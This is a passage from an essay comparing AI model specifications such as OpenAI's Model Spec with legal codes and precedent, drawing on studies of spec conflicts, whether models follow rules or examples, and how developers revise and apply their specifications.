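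In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) looked for requests that a specification handles badly. They generated more than 300,000 requests that force a choice between two values. In one, a user about to address a company's board asks for a paragraph promising, without caveats, that moving to cloud computing will halve costs. Twelve models answered the requests, and three of them also checked the replies of five OpenAI models against the full Model Spec.

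In a random sample, most of the judges found fault with all five replies to 1.1 percent of requests. The figure was 5.1 percent for requests on which the OpenAI models had strongly disagreed. Zhang and colleagues conclude that strong disagreement often reveals a defect in the text. The judges also interpreted the text differently from one another. Any two of them agreed on between 68 and 77 percent of replies, which is only moderately better than chance. For example, one judge saw nothing wrong with a reply that explained a simplified formula for approving bank loans, while another thought it broke the rule on regulated advice because it lacked a disclaimer.

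These figures don't measure how often the Model Spec fails in ordinary use, because the researchers chose requests to cause trouble. Xie and colleagues add that models may disagree because of how developers trained them, even if the text is clear. To examine the text itself, they had a language model search related rules at the same level of authority for conflicts. It reported 13, and the researchers confirmed five.

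One of the five arises when a user asks a model to add comments to faulty code and return only the code. Under one rule the model should leave everything else unchanged, and under another its code should run, so it cannot follow both. Two sensible sections of the Prussian code could conflict in the same way. Xie and colleagues also found that many apparent conflicts disappeared once they took the worked examples and exceptions into account. That is a good reason to include examples even in a text made mostly of rules.

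People can also disagree about what an example implies. All the OpenAI models in the stress test refused to write an essay claiming that vaccines do more harm than good. Zhang and colleagues thought the refusals contradicted the example of the tobacco company, where the model should help with a business plan without moralizing. A common-law lawyer would probably try to distinguish the two cases, since the business plan need not contain any false statements.

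### Do models follow rules or examples?

A specification that contains both rules and examples may contradict itself. *When Specifications Conflict* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested how models respond to such contradictions, using 550 pairs of conflicting mathematical instructions. Suppose a sentence tells the model to double a number and add three, while ten worked examples show numbers doubled with five added. Given the number 10, the model will answer 23 if it follows the sentence and 25 if it follows the examples. The researchers varied the order of the two instructions and which one was given as examples.

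When prose conflicted with examples, answers that matched one of the two matched the prose in 77.8 percent of cases. When formal notation conflicted with examples, they matched the notation in 93 percent. But the models differed widely. Llama-3.3-70B followed examples over prose 3 percent of the time, while GPT-5.4-nano did so 56 percent of the time. More capable models tended to follow examples more often than weaker ones from the same family, so the preference for prose may fade as models improve.

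Unlike most rules of conduct, the mathematical sentence also contained the whole answer, whereas the model had to work out a formula from the examples. "Be reasonable" is much less complete, and a decided case with reasons is more informative than a pair of numbers. The safest conclusion is that drafters should state whether the rule or the examples prevail when they conflict, as the sponsors of the Uniform Commercial Code did in 1952 for its text and official comments.

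Models seem to be good at applying legal texts that others have written. Posner and Saran gave language models the materials from two of the experiments on judges described earlier. In the war-crimes appeal, precedent strongly influenced GPT-4o and sympathy for the defendant did not, the reverse of what researchers had found among American judges. In the car-accident case, GPT-5 made the legally correct choice every time, under both the rule and the standard, while the human judges did so about half the time.

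If that holds more widely, standards backed by precedents may give better notice of what a model will do than of what a judge will do. But the correct answer under that standard was debatable. When a model always gives the same answer to such a question, people can predict it if they know which answer it gives, but they might not have learned this from the text.

### Caputo's case for combining rules and cases

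In *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, Caputo (2026) argues that judges and AI models face the same task of applying general language to situations its writers did not foresee, guided by patterns from the past. Judges draw these patterns from precedents, and models draw them from training data. On this view, rules and cases depend on each other. A rule shows what the cases have in common, and applying it to varied cases exposes and resolves its ambiguities.

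The evidence so far fits this view. In the tenant's example, the cases became useful once one of them came with a reason, and worked examples resolved many apparent conflicts in the Model Spec. Training data is less comparable to precedent. Lawyers can name the precedent that decided a case and argue that it does not apply, but it is usually impossible to tell which of billions of documents led a model to its answer. A published collection of cases would be closer to precedent in this respect.

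Caputo discusses common-law precedent and notes in a footnote that *jurisprudence constante*, the civil-law reliance on a series of consistent decisions, might be interesting to explore for AI. One way to apply it would be to let a case guide the model only after enough reviewers had independently approved the same reply. Feng and colleagues made a related point, that cases on which people have no firm view make poor precedents, but they were still looking for a way to tell when they had collected enough judgments.

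Fon and Parisi's model suggests that a high threshold would leave many questions unsettled. But a developer can ask ten reviewers about the same request in a day, while courts may wait decades for ten similar disputes. Both points are inferences from the law, and somebody would have to test them on AI models.

### Where the analogy with courts breaks down

Much of the doctrine of precedent exists to make a legal system's many judges agree. A single AI model may answer millions of people, which removes one source of inconsistency, although developers build some randomness into its replies and small changes in the wording of a request can alter them. But if the model misreads a rule, everyone who asks that question may get the wrong answer until the developer notices, whereas a trial judge who misreads a statute gets one case wrong, and a higher court may correct it.

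A model's users also usually have less at stake than the parties to a lawsuit. Bentham objected that judges punished people under rules announced only after they had acted, but a user usually loses only a little time when a model unexpectedly refuses a request. Advance notice of the rules matters more to a business that has built a product on the model's current behavior, or to someone who lets a model act on their files and cannot undo the result.

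Developers can test a specification before anyone relies on it, on a scale no legislature can match. They can generate thousands of requests and compare the replies, which reduces the work of investigating a problem in advance. In Kaplow's analysis, that work is the main burden of writing a rule, so it should be worth settling more questions by rule than it would be in law. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presents tests of how well models follow the Model Spec. Users can also test a model themselves by asking it hypothetical questions, whereas courts seldom rule on disputes that have not happened.

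Testing does not overcome Portalis's objection, though. OpenAI accepts that real use produces rare situations that no training process can fully cover.

A developer can also rewrite its specification at will. France took two centuries to overhaul its contract law, while OpenAI announced four updates to the Model Spec between September 2025 and August 2026. The first update gave part of the text priority over instructions that had previously ranked equally with it. A developer could therefore write the lessons of decided cases into its rules within weeks, and readers would not have to search for them elsewhere. The drawback is the instability that Leoni feared from legislatures. Regular release notes reduce it, but a business that planned around last year's text still has to adapt.

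A statute normally binds judges from the day it takes effect, but a new specification does not change a model by itself. OpenAI usually aims for its specification to describe behavior up to three months ahead of the present, and training may lag behind. A reader may therefore understand the specification perfectly and still be wrong about how today's model behaves.

No independent court reviews how a developer applies its own specification. Legal systems limit ambiguity partly through appeals, but AI training has no equivalent (He et al.). The developer writes the text, chooses the models that judge compliance, and decides what to change. Prussia's royal commission was in a similar position, since nobody could correct its mistakes.

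Published reasons and cases would help outsiders notice when a developer departs from its own text, but a court also rules on the departures brought before it. When Xie and colleagues reported the five inconsistencies they had found, OpenAI responded positively and began discussing them internally, but it had no obligation to rule on them or explain its decision.
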